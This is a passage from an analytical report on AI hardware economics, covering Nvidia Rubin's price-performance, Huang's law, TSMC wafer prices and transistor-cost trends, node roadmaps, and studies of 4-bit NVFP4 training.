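Rubin is on the trend only for a buyer who uses low-precision number formats and counts the price of the chip alone rather than the whole rack. A developer who trains with 16-bit numbers gets no more computation per dollar from Rubin than from the previous generation, and possibly less.

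The memory shortage is probably temporary, so Rubin's price-performance may improve in a year or two. Bernstein estimates that memory and storage add $3.2 million to the cost of each rack, compared with about $2 million at earlier prices. Nvidia is also reportedly fitting less memory to save money (TechNews, *記憶體太貴了！輝達正降低 Vera Rubin NV72 機櫃平台記憶體容量減少成本*, 2026). But even at the earlier memory prices, the rack would cost about $7.9 million and deliver only 1.8 times the 8-bit performance per dollar of a $4 million GB200 rack.

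From the GB200 to Rubin, memory bandwidth per dollar grew by at least 10% a year, faster than the long-run 7.8%. Rubin has 2.75 times the bandwidth of a GB200, which works out to 1.2 to 1.7 times as much bandwidth per dollar, depending on the prices used.

The results per watt resemble those per dollar. Bernstein puts the Rubin rack's power at 220 kilowatts, and a GB200 rack draws about 120 to 130. Peak 8-bit performance per watt therefore roughly doubled, while 16-bit performance per watt fell slightly.

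Rubin Ultra, planned for 2027, is harder to assess because its design may be changing. Bank of America estimates a price of $21 million for a rack called Kyber, which has 144 GPUs with 576 gigabytes of memory each. If every GPU had four dies and twice Rubin's speed, the rack would be four times as fast as a $6 million Rubin rack at 3.5 times the price. Performance per dollar would be only 14% higher, about a year after Rubin.

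Nvidia may never sell the four-die version of Rubin Ultra. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*, relays a report that the company dropped it over manufacturing concerns. A week later, SemiAnalysis said that Kyber had slipped by more than a year, to 2028, reportedly because one circuit board is very hard to make, according to The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* (2026). TechNews' *SemiAnalysis 再爆 Kyber 延後，輝達否認* (2026) reports Nvidia's response that its roadmap had not changed. Since then, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* has reported tests with as little as 192 gigabytes of memory, less than Rubin has now. Rubin Ultra can't be used as a data point until its design and price are settled.

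### Huang's law

People quote much faster growth rates as Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The best-known version is a 25-fold improvement every five years, or 1.9-fold a year. In 2024 Nvidia presented another, a thousandfold improvement in eight years, or 2.4-fold a year. Both describe a chip's speed and leave out its price.

The eight-year version of Huang's law compares the P100's 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second with the B200's 20,000 trillion, but the B200 figure is a sparse rate for 4-bit numbers. Halving it to remove sparsity leaves 10,000 trillion, and converting from 4 to 16 bits leaves about 2,500 trillion. The gain is then 132-fold instead of a thousandfold. The B200 also has two dies where the P100 had one, so the gain per die is 66-fold, or 1.7-fold a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues object to using Huang's law for prediction because number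 formats cannot keep getting shorter.

### What the gains consisted of

Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, has published a breakdown of the company's gains by cause. *Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt) describes a 2023 talk in which Dally explained how inference speed on a single GPU had risen a thousandfold in ten years. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the breakdown to the B200 and a 5,000-fold gain in twelve years. The factors for the individual causes multiply to the totals, apart from rounding.

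| Cause | Ten years, to the H100 | Twelve years, to the B200 | Can it recur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 | Hardly, at 4 bits |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 | Hardly, little overhead is left |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 | Yes, with each node |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 | Only with still sparser models |
| Die area per package | – | 2 | Yes, but buyers pay for the area |
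| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 | |

"Complex instructions" are mainly the commands that run the matrix units. Before a GPU calculates anything, it has to fetch and decode an instruction and fetch the numbers, which takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) in Dally's example. A single 16-bit multiply-and-add uses only 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead is twenty times the energy of the calculation itself. A matrix instruction has the same overhead but does many multiplications at once, which together use 110 picojoules or more. By Dally's figures, the overhead is now 16–22% of the energy used for calculation. Eliminating it would improve efficiency by a factor of about 1.2 at most, so little further growth can come from this source.

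Sparsity requires at least two of every four neighbouring weights to be zero, so the chip can skip half of the multiplications. Many models cannot use it without losing accuracy, and the price-performance estimates above mostly exclude it.

Dally's measure rose fivefold in one generation, from the H100 to the B200, mostly through gains that are hard to repeat. Halving the bits per number gave a factor of 2, adding a second die gave another 2, and the manufacturing process gave only 1.2, while instructions and sparsity added nothing.

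Dally's figures also show that efficiency rose 1,250-fold in twelve years, less than speed did, because the chips' power draw quadrupled. Excluding the gains from shorter number formats and sparsity, performance per watt rose about 20-fold, or 28% a year.

### Density or design

Dally credits the manufacturing process with only a 2.5-fold gain in ten years, or 1.1-fold a year. A reply under Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* credits it with far more. It estimates that, at constant precision and without sparsity, FLOP/s per square millimetre grew about 1.35-fold a year, with transistor density contributing about 1.25-fold and chip design about 1.1-fold.

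The two accounts nearly agree on the total gain, but Dally attributes most of it to design, while the reply attributes most of it to density. Without shorter formats and sparsity, Dally's thousandfold gain over ten years falls to 31-fold, the product of 12.5 from design and 2.5 from the process. The reply's rates compound to about 24-fold per unit of area, the product of 2.6 from design and 9.3 from density.

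Both divisions are defensible because the two causes depend on each other. Nvidia could not have built large matrix units without the extra transistors, and the matrix units made good use of those transistors. Dally's process factor seems to cover only what better transistors would have done for an unchanged design. For a forecast, it is more useful to ask what another doubling of transistor density would bring now that chips already have matrix units.

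The change from the H100 to Rubin suggests how much of the growth came from adding transistors and how much from better design. The H100 has 80 billion transistors on one die, which is close to the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Rubin has two dies of about that size, with 168 billion transistors on each. Density therefore rose 2.1-fold in four years, or 1.2-fold a year, and the second die doubled the total again, to 4.2 times as many transistors. Rubin's 16-bit speed is 4 times the H100's, so the extra transistors account for the whole gain at 16 bits. The designers concentrated on short formats, which raised 8-bit speed by a further factor of 2.2.

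The second die raised price-performance much less than it raised speed. An H100 cost $30,000 in 2023, and a Rubin with its memory costs $60,000 to $70,000. In nominal dollars, 16-bit FLOP/s per dollar rose 1.7- to 2-fold from the H100 to the Rubin, or 14–19% a year over four years. That is close to the growth in density alone and less than half of the headline 49%.

There is a good argument for not discarding the one-time gains altogether. Nvidia's engineers have found a new one in almost every generation, and a steady supply of them has the same effect on growth as a trend. Dally expects another tenfold improvement in hardware efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement. A 2015 forecast that excluded matrix units and short number formats because nobody could name them yet would have been badly wrong.

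Still, the largest sources of gains in Dally's list have clear limits. Number formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 4, and instruction overhead has fallen from 2,000% of the useful work to less than 25%. New gains of the same size would have to come from somewhere else. A forecast can allow for them, but it should do so in a separate and uncertain term, because extrapolating the historical rate assumes them implicitly. Transistor density is the part of past growth most likely to continue, at 1.1- to 1.25-fold a year depending on the estimate, but buyers keep that gain only to the extent that wafer prices rise more slowly than density.

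## Estimating transistor density and cost per transistor

The cost of one working transistor follows from the price of the wafer and the number of working transistors on it:

cost per transistor = wafer price ÷ (usable area × transistor density × yield)

A standard wafer is 300 mm across and has an area of 70,686 mm². Some of the area at the edge is wasted because dies are rectangular and the wafer is round. Yield is the share of dies that work. *CarbonPATH* (2026), which describes a design tool for AI systems built from several dies, calculates the cost of each die by dividing the wafer cost by the number of dies per wafer and by the yield.

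### Why large dies cost more per transistor

A single defect can ruin a die of any size. A large die is more likely to contain one, and it takes more transistors with it when it fails. Engineers often estimate yield with the negative binomial model:

Y = (1 + A × d₀ ÷ α)^−α

Here A is the die's area and d₀ is the number of defects per square centimetre. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026) uses this model because it accounts for clustered defects. A lower α means that defects cluster more, which leaves more dies without any defects.

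Suppose a wafer has 0.1 defects per square centimetre and α is 3. It holds about 640 dies of 100 mm², of which 91% work, or 64 dies of 800 mm², roughly the size of an H100, of which 49% work. Working dies make up 82% of the wafer's area with the small dies and 36% with the large ones, so a transistor on a large die costs 2.3 times as much. Chipmakers recover part of this loss by building in spare units and switching off the faulty ones.

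Accelerators also have lower transistor densities than foundries quote, since the quoted figures are peak values for the densest logic circuits. The H100 has about 100 million transistors per mm², whereas the usual peak figure for its process family, N5, is 171 million.

### On-chip memory has almost stopped shrinking

Part of the gap comes from SRAM, the fast memory built into the processor. An SRAM cell stores one bit in a loop of two inverters, circuits that each output the opposite of their input. Each inverter's output keeps the other's steady, which only works reliably if their transistors closely match. *The Future of Memory* (2025) explains that near atomic dimensions, small manufacturing differences upset this match and weaken the signal. Logic circuits don't have this problem because each stage restores the signal before passing it on.

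TSMC's smallest SRAM cell measured 0.021 square micrometres at N5. Patel and Ahmad (2022) report in *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?* that the first version of N3 reduced it by 5%, but N3E, the version most customers use, went back to 0.021. They therefore estimate that a typical chip (50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog by area) is only 1.3 times as dense on N3E as on N5. As a rough check, if logic shrank 1.6-fold and nothing else shrank, the chip would still need 81% of its old area, so its density would rise 1.23-fold.

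Sources conflict on the size of the SRAM cell in TSMC's N2 process. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* reported about 0.0175 square micrometres, a figure inferred from the density of whole memory arrays. Lapedus, in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, covers TSMC's later conference paper, in which the cell is still 0.021 square micrometres and the array is about 10% denser. The later figure is more credible because an array also contains supporting circuits, which TSMC can shrink without shrinking the cells.

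### The step from N3 to N2

Live in the Future's *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Cost $30,000 Each* compiled estimates of wafer price and peak density for ten nodes. For N3 it uses $20,000 and 292 million transistors per mm², and for N2 $30,000 and 358 million. With no allowance for yield or edge losses:

N3: $20,000 ÷ (70,686 × 292 million) = $0.97 per billion transistors

N2: $30,000 ÷ (70,686 × 358 million) = $1.18 per billion transistors

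On these inputs, a transistor costs 22% more on N2 than on the older node, but this result depends on the wafer price. Because N2 is about 1.23 times as dense, a transistor would cost the same on both nodes if an N2 wafer cost about $24,600, and less on N2 if the wafer were cheaper.

PhoneArena put N2 wafers at $22,000 to $24,000, which would reverse the conclusion. That range is weak evidence because it applies a reported increase of 10–20% to the $20,000 price for N3, while the report started from a much higher N3 price. According to TechNode (2025), N3 wafers sold for $25,000 to $27,000 and N2 wafers for about $30,000. Cost per transistor still falls slightly on those figures, but only because N3 is more expensive than Live in the Future assumed.

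The density gain is uncertain too. TSMC claims 15% over N3E for mixed designs and up to 20% for pure logic, both less than the 23% used in the calculation above. If the gain is 15% and an N3 wafer costs $20,000, the break-even price drops to $23,000.

| Prices used | N3 wafer | N2 wafer | Change in cost per transistor if density rises 15% | If density rises 23% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live in the Future | $20,000 | $30,000 | +30% | +22% |
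| PhoneArena | $20,000 | $22,000–24,000 | −4% to +4% | −10% to −2% |
| TechNode | $25,000–27,000 | $30,000 | −3% to +4% | −10% to −2% |

The cost per transistor is higher for accelerators. With a $16,000 wafer and the yield assumed earlier, an 800 mm² die with 80 billion transistors costs about $6.35 per billion transistors, nearly five times Live in the Future's $1.32 for the same node. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates a similar cost, about $5.40, using a proprietary model of large AI dies at N5.

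### Which prices to trust

TSMC doesn't publish its wafer prices, which vary with order volume. Its financial accounts are the most reliable source, but they only give averages. TrendForce reported an average of $6,611 per 300 mm wafer at the end of 2023, up from $5,384 a year earlier. This average includes cheaper wafers from older nodes, so it can't be used to determine the price of an N2 wafer.

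TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart and models their cost, is the best independent source for individual nodes because it has tested its estimates against TSMC's financial results. Jones (2025) reports in *IEDM 2025* that customers had told the firm to expect a price of $20,000 to $25,000 per N3 wafer. After production began, TechInsights analysed those results and concluded that the volume price was below $20,000 "by thousands of dollars". Jones expected N2 wafers to sell for less than $30,000 in volume. If N3 wafers sold for $17,000 and N2 is 15% denser, N2 wafers would have to sell for less than about $19,600 to lower the cost per transistor, so even a price well under $30,000 could raise it.

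Press reports that cite unnamed suppliers come next. Several give $30,000 for N2, but they may not be independent. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* attributes the figure to one newspaper, the *China Times*, and gives $25,000 as the earlier expectation. Compilations such as Live in the Future's and calculations such as PhoneArena's can be no more reliable than the reports they use.

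### When transistors stopped getting cheaper

Analysts disagree about whether cost per transistor stopped falling at 28 nm, around 2012, at N3 a decade later, or not at all.

Or-Bach argued in 2014 that cost per transistor stopped falling at 28 nm. In 2023 Google's Milind Shah presented supporting data at a chip conference, showing that the old 30% fall in cost per generation had stalled at that node and that cost "remains flat gen over gen". Or-Bach has a stake in the claim because he heads a company that develops 3D chips, the main alternative to shrinking transistors, but Shah has no obvious stake in it.

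Greg Yeric of the chip designer ARM objected that the graphs of rising costs then circulating all came from one consultancy's model. *Moore's Law at 50* (McLellan, 2016) reports Yeric's argument that such forecasts put too much weight on early data from a new node and too little on later improvements in yield. In Yeric's figures, cost per transistor kept falling for a chip made in 100 million copies but was much flatter for one made in 300,000, because the fixed cost of design and masks was spread over fewer copies.

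Live in the Future's estimates also show transistors per dollar still rising after 28 nm, but more slowly, by 10% a year from 2011 to 2022 compared with 22% a year from 2004 to 2011. These estimates use peak densities, however, so they probably overstate the gains in real chips.

Based on circuit dimensions, Patel and Ahmad estimate that N3 is at most 56% denser than N5. They estimate that wafer prices rose about 35%, so N3 provides at most about 15% more transistors per dollar, which they call the weakest improvement of any major node in over 50 years. The typical chip gets only 30% denser, so its cost per transistor was flat or slightly higher.

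An *EE Times* article carried by Design & Reuse places the turning point at N2, based on the jump from $20,000 to $30,000. Bajarin also finds that the old economics lasted through N3E and ended at N2. In Bajarin's model, a billion transistors on a large AI die cost about $11 at A16, the node after N2, twice as much as at N5. Bajarin is more confident in the direction of the change than in the dollar figures.

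Nvidia's transistor counts provide a check that doesn't depend on quoted densities. Rubin, made on N3P, has 2.1 times as many transistors per die as the H100. If an H100 wafer cost $16,000, a Rubin wafer costs $20,000 to $27,000, and yields are equal, then accelerator transistors still got cheaper at N3, with transistors per dollar rising 1.2- to 1.7-fold in four years, or 6–14% a year. Some of that gain didn't come from the new node, because Blackwell already had 1.3 times as many transistors per die as the H100 on what SemiAnalysis lists as an improved version of the same process.

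The steady 30% reduction in cost per transistor at each node ended around 28 nm. For chips with a lot of SRAM, most of the remaining reduction had disappeared by N3. The remaining disagreement is about N2, which could be slightly cheaper or substantially more expensive per transistor, depending on a price that TSMC keeps secret.

### Manufacturing cost and TSMC's pricing power

A wafer's price can rise because it costs more to make or because TSMC can charge more for it, and only the higher production cost is a consequence of shrinking transistors.

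Manufacturing has become more expensive. Bajarin estimates that a factory producing 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at N5 and costs $28–30 billion at N2 and A16. TSMC once reused 60–70% of its equipment at a new node but can now reuse much less. Much of the extra cost is in lithography, which uses light to print the circuit pattern on the wafer. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which cost around $200 million each. The first version of N3 had about 25 EUV layers, almost twice as many as N5, and some of them needed more than one exposure.

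From N5 to N2, the factory cost per wafer rose 1.75- to 1.9-fold, while density rose about 1.5-fold for a typical chip (1.3 × 1.15). Capital cost per transistor therefore rose 17–25% in nominal dollars. US consumer prices rose by about as much over the same period, so the cost per transistor was roughly flat in constant dollars.

TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after manufacturing costs, has grown at the same time. It rose from 46% in 2019 to 56% in 2024, according to the company's annual reports, and TSMC (2026) reported 67.7% for the second quarter of 2026. A wafer that cost $100 to make thus sold for an average of $185 in 2019 and $310 in 2026, or 1.67 times as much. Pricing power explains only part of the increase. TSMC's finance chief also credits lower costs and fuller factories, and N2 earns a below-average margin while production is ramping up.

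The price of existing nodes is a clearer sign. A node normally gets cheaper to make as yields improve and the factory pays off its equipment. Yet TSMC raised prices for some N3 wafers by up to 15% in mid-2026 because demand exceeded supply, according to *追随三星，台积电所有制程，涨价10~15%？* (董). *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026) relays a report of a further 5–10% increase on advanced nodes in 2027, plus a 10–15% premium for customers who want more capacity for AI and similar chips than they had ordered. By November, *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (TechSpot, 2026) reported increases of up to 20%. TSMC declined to comment on its pricing, but said it sets prices with long-term customer value in mind, not short-term market conditions (박, 2026, *TSMC, 내년 반도체 생산가격 최대 10% 올린다*).

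These increases can make a new node look better than it is. If the price of N3 rises from $20,000 to $26,000 and N2 costs $30,000, a customer choosing between them today pays about the same per transistor. But N2 transistors cost 22–30% more than N3 transistors did when N3 was new, and that is the comparison needed to forecast price-performance over time.

A higher margin can also fall again. At the 2019 margin, the same wafers would cost 40% less, but this would be a one-time gain and would require weaker demand or a serious rival. Samsung is not currently undercutting TSMC, as 董 reports that Samsung raised its own prices for 4 nm and 5 nm chips by 10–15% in July 2026.

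### The node roadmap

N2 replaced the FinFET, the transistor design that the industry had used for a decade, with the gate-all-around transistor. A transistor is a switch in which a gate controls the current through a channel. In a FinFET, the channel is an upright fin with the gate on three sides. When the channel is very short, current leaks through even when the switch is off. A gate-all-around transistor leaks less because its channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets, each surrounded by the gate on all four sides.

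A16 adds backside power delivery. On ordinary chips, power and signal wires compete for space. To separate them, TSMC builds the transistors, bonds the wafer face down to a second one, grinds the original wafer down to a few micrometres, and lays the power wiring on its back. These extra steps are expensive. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* relays a rumoured price, probably for A16. If the rumour is right, A16 transistors will cost 36–40% more than N2 ones.

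The table combines the gains that TSMC (2026) announced with those listed in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). "Power" is the change in power use at the same speed.

| Node | Production | Compared with | Density | Power | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | Late 2025 | N3E | 1.15-fold | −25% to −30% | Gate-all-around transistors |
| A16 | 2027 | N2P | 1.07- to 1.10-fold | −15% to −20% | Backside power |
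| N2U | 2028 | N2P | 1.02- to 1.03-fold (logic) | −8% to −10% | Refinement of N2 |
| A14 | 2028 | N2 | 1.2-fold | −25% to −30% | Second-generation gate-all-around |
| A13 | 2029 | A14 | 1.06-fold | No figure | 3% linear shrink |
| A12 | 2029 | A16 | No figure | No figure | A14's transistors with backside power |

TSMC aims A16 and A12 at AI chips and most of its other nodes at phones. Tom's Hardware expects A12 to improve on A16 by about as much as A14 improves on N2. On that assumption, density rises about 1.5-fold from N3E in 2023 to A12 in 2029, or 7% a year. Power per transistor at a fixed speed falls by 52–61% over the same period, so the number of transistors each watt can power rises by 13–17% a year. How much AI workloads benefit from either gain depends on the chip's design and memory.

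Accelerator designers adopt these nodes late. Rubin, Amazon's Trainium3 and Google's recent TPUs all use versions of N3, which entered production in 2022, although AMD has moved the compute dies of its MI400 to N2. Chips made on A12 may therefore not reach buyers in large numbers until 2030 or 2031.

High-NA lithography could also matter in the 2030s. Its optics gather light over a wider angle, so it can print finer lines in one exposure. Intel plans to use it for its 14A node from 2027 or 2028, whereas TSMC doesn't need it for any node through 2029 and considers the machines very expensive. Each exposure covers only half the usual area, which is a drawback for accelerators because a full-size die would have to be split or stitched together from two exposures.

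The other change is the complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, which stacks the two types of transistor used in logic circuits. These now sit side by side. Stacking them fits two transistors in the space of one, so it could at most double density, but the wiring to the lower transistor will use some of the space saved. TSMC's roadmap through 2029 does not include CFETs, so there is no production figure for their density or power gain.

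### A forecast that GPU progress would end by 2035

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, 2022) projected that GPU progress would end between 2027 and 2035. Its model, fitted to data on 1,948 GPUs, predicts 32-bit speed, excluding matrix units, from process size in nanometres and number of cores. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu extended the trends in both variables until transistors reached about 0.7 nm, roughly the scale of a few silicon atoms, and cores had too few transistors to work well if made any smaller. Across 1,000 simulations, the median year in which transistors stopped shrinking was 2030. Designers could keep adding smaller cores until 2033, after which performance stayed flat at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

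On its own measure, the forecast has held up fairly well so far. Nvidia lists the H100 at about 0.67 × 10¹⁴ 32-bit FLOP/s outside the matrix units, and Rubin at about 1.3 × 10¹⁴, which is just inside the predicted range. Rubin has two dies, however, so 32-bit speed per die has not risen since 2022. This is because Nvidia used the additional transistors for matrix units and shorter number formats, which the model leaves out, and not because of the atomic limit on transistor size. 16-bit speed per die doubled in the same period.

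The weaker part of the model is its use of process size, because node names no longer measure a length, as *The Node Is Nonsense* also points out. In the first version of N3, neighbouring gates are 45 nm apart, so a limit of 0.7 nm on the node's name is a poor guide to how much further transistors can shrink. The names still follow their old pattern, with A14 standing for 1.4 nm, or 0.7 times the 2 nm of N2. That step would once have doubled density, but now adds 20%. Density progress slowed gradually and well before the model's limit, whereas the model projects steady progress followed by a sudden stop.

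Hobbhahn and Besiroglu list several of these omissions, including 3D designs and the possibility that shrinking would slow before it stopped. They cite an estimate that density could still rise 20- to 100-fold, with the higher figure depending on cheap 3D stacking. They give a price-performance of 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar for the final GPUs, but that is about what one such GPU would compute in three years. If the GPU cost $10,000, a dollar would buy about 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

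### Yearly gains to use in a forecast

A reasonable range for transistor density growth in the 2030s is 4–10% a year, with a central estimate of 7%. The central estimate extrapolates TSMC's roadmap from N3E to A12. Growth would be about 4% if later nodes arrive every three years and add 12% each, and about 10% if CFETs add a third to the central estimate's density over the decade. These rates are all far below the 20% a year between the H100 and Rubin, partly because Nvidia has less room left to pack transistors more tightly. Rubin has about 210 million transistors per mm², against N3's quoted peak of 292 million, so closing that gap would give a one-time gain of at most 1.4-fold.

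Cost per transistor could rise or fall. Factory cost per wafer has risen about 11% a year since N5, or 7% after inflation, which would cancel the density gain in the central estimate. If wafer prices rise 4% a year in constant dollars and density grows 10%, a dollar buys 6% more transistors each year. If wafer prices rise 7% and density grows 4%, it buys 3% fewer. Transistors per dollar therefore change by −3% to +6% a year, with a central estimate near zero, assuming that TSMC's margin doesn't change.

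For now, this has little effect on what accelerators cost. At $25,000 to $27,000 a wafer and the yield assumed above, Rubin's two dies cost around $1,650, less than 3% of the chip's estimated price of $60,000 or more.

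## Estimating what remains in lower-precision arithmetic

Even if a dollar buys about the same number of transistors every year, chips can still deliver more FLOP/s per dollar by using fewer transistors for each operation. Switching to shorter number formats has reduced the transistors needed per operation several times, but the shortest format on current accelerators already has only 4 bits.

### Why shorter numbers are cheaper

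To multiply two binary numbers, a chip multiplies every digit of one significand (the number's significant digits) by every digit of the other and adds the results, much as in long multiplication. If each significand has p digits, that takes p² one-bit products, so halving the digits cuts the multiplier's area and energy to roughly a quarter. Memory traffic falls only in proportion to each number's total bits.

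The table shows how common formats divide their bits. Each format also has a sign bit. The significand is one digit longer than the fraction, because its leading digit is almost always 1 and the chip doesn't store it.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | One-bit products per multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 576 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 121 |
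| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 64 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 16 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 9 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 |

BF16, which has the same range as FP32 but less precision, is the usual 16-bit format for training and the baseline in most of the studies below.

Going from BF16 to FP4 cuts the number of one-bit products in each multiplication 16-fold, but peak speed rises by less. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a technical report by Nvidia, reports a fourfold gain on the GB200 and a sixfold gain on the GB300. On Rubin the gain is 8.75-fold. One reason is that the chip still adds each product to a high-precision running sum, and the circuits that do this addition don't shrink with the inputs.

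### Sharing a scale factor

FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. The largest value is 12 times the smallest positive one, which is far too narrow a range for a neural network. Block scaling widens the range by dividing a group of neighbouring numbers by a shared scale factor before rounding them, then multiplying the results by the same factor.

MXFP4, an industry standard, has one 8-bit scale for every 32 numbers, and the scale must be a power of two. Nvidia's NVFP4 has one scale for every 16 numbers and stores it in FP8, which also allows values between the powers of two. NVFP4 also uses one FP32 factor for the whole matrix to keep these scales within FP8's range. With the block scales included, MXFP4 takes 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 takes 4.5.

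Suppose a block contains 0.08, −0.60, 1.20 and 2.25, and 2.25 is its largest number. NVFP4 scales the largest number to 6, so the scale is 2.25 ÷ 6 = 0.375. MXFP4 cannot store 0.375 and rounds it up to 0.5.

| Original | Divided by 0.375 | Nearest FP4 value | NVFP4 result | MXFP4 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.60 | −1.6 | −1.5 | −0.5625 | −0.5 |
| 1.20 | 3.2 | 3 | 1.125 | 1 |
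| 2.25 | 6 | 6 | 2.25 | 2 |

A single outlier can make the other values in a block much less accurate. If the same block also contained 24, the NVFP4 scale would be 4, so −0.60 would become 0, and 1.20 and 2.25 would both become 2. Nvidia found that scaling each block by its largest value left an accuracy gap when it converted its Nemotron 3 Super model to NVFP4 after training.

### What scaling laws predicted

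In 2024, 4-bit training looked like a poor bargain. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 language models at precisions from 3 to 16 bits. They found that lowering the precision has about the same effect as removing parameters. A model with N parameters and P bits performs like a full-precision model with

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

parameters, where γ measures the model's sensitivity to rounding. The cube appears because the weights, the activations (the numbers passed between layers) and the attention cache each lose precision separately.

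Their cost model assumes that training cost is proportional to the number of bits, so fewer bits allow a larger model for the same money. A γ of 4 roughly reproduces their results. For a fixed number of training tokens, it gives the following trade-off:

| Bits | Effective share of parameters | Parameters affordable, relative to 16 bits | Effective parameters for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|
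| 16 | 95% | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 65% | 2 | 1.37 |
| 4 | 25% | 4 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 6% | 8 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 1% | 16 | 0.18 |

Kumar and colleagues put the optimal precision at 7 to 8 bits and warned that going below 4 bits would require models more than four times as large. But their largest model had only 1.7 billion parameters, and they fitted their scaling law to integer formats. They also noted that changes to the model's architecture can close much of the gap.

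Better methods soon reduced the penalty. Castro, Panferov and colleagues (2025), in *Quartet*, trained small models with MXFP4 in all the main matrix multiplications. They estimated that a 4-bit model performs like an 8-bit one with 64% as many parameters and 94% as much training data. Under the older law, the equivalent 8-bit model would have only 39% as many parameters.

Even so, the net gain was small. To match an 8-bit model, a developer would need about 1.56 times as many parameters and 1.06 times as many tokens, and therefore 1.66 times as many operations. Castro and colleagues measured training speeds up to 1.8 times those of FP8 on an RTX 5090, a gaming GPU. Dividing 1.8 by 1.66 leaves a gain of 8%. But they estimated the penalties on models with 30 million parameters, and later work at larger scale found smaller penalties.

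### Training large models in 4 bits

Training a layer takes three matrix multiplications. One computes the layer's output, and the other two compute gradients, which show how to change the weights to reduce the model's prediction error. *Optimizing Large Language Model Training Using FP4 Quantization* (2025) reported 4-bit training of models with up to 13 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with results close to those of BF16 training. But the method kept the gradients at higher precision, so it could speed up only one of the three multiplications, as Chmiel, Fishman and colleagues (2025) point out in *FP4 All the Way*.

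Chmiel and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens using NVFP4 for weights, activations and gradients. They used stochastic rounding for the gradients. Ordinary rounding always turns 0.3 into 0.5, the nearest FP4 value, and such errors can add up over many steps. Stochastic rounding turns 0.3 into 0.5 with 60% probability and into 0 otherwise, so the average is still 0.3.

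Stochastic rounding removes rounding bias but adds noise. Chmiel and colleagues calculated that training stops making useful progress once the typical gradient is smaller than about 1.7 times the rounding noise. Gradients tend to shrink as the model improves, so 4-bit arithmetic does the most harm late in training. In their run, a short final phase with BF16 gradients closed the small remaining gap.

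In a 2025 report, Nvidia extended NVFP4 training to a model with 12 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. Its recipe also spreads out outliers with a Hadamard transform, which replaces numbers with weighted sums and differences. In the simplest case, the pair (8, 0) becomes (5.7, 5.7), so neither number dominates the scale. The 4-bit model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for its FP8 counterpart. It did worse on coding, at 56.7% against 59.5%, though Nvidia suspected the gap was partly noise.

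The largest documented 4-bit training run is Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which used 20 trillion tokens. The model has 550 billion parameters but uses only 55 billion for each token. Nvidia branched off from the main run at three points, switched each branch to BF16 for 74 billion tokens, and compared the losses, rather than training a second copy entirely in BF16.

The table also includes two studies of improved recipes, *Quartet II* (Panferov, Schultheis and colleagues, 2026) and *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026).

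| Study | Parameters (used per token) | Tokens | Baseline | Loss compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chmiel and colleagues | 7 billion | 200 billion | BF16 | Slightly higher, until the final phase |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | FP8 | Just over 1.5% higher |
| Panferov and colleagues | Up to 1.9 billion | 38 billion | BF16 | Gap 15–25% smaller than with earlier NVFP4 methods |
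| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | Less than 1.2% higher |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 32 billion (3 billion) | 1 trillion | BF16 | Less than 0.81% higher |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion (55 billion) | 20 trillion | BF16 branches | Less than 0.4% higher on average |

Closing even a 1% gap in loss can take many more tokens. In Nvidia's comparison of the two 4-bit formats, an 8-billion-parameter model's loss was about 1.5% above BF16 with NVFP4 and 2.5% above with MXFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4. If each percentage point always takes 36% more tokens to close, a gap of 0.4% takes about 13% more. The true figure for a model like Nemotron 3 Ultra is probably higher, because loss falls more slowly late in a long run. The short BF16 branches may also understate the damage, since they started from weights already trained in 4 bits.

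The remaining gap in loss may not matter much in practice. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a smaller model in the same family, Nvidia tried switching to 8 bits for the last 1.6 trillion tokens of a test run. The loss improved but benchmark accuracy didn't, so Nvidia trained the final model in NVFP4 throughout.

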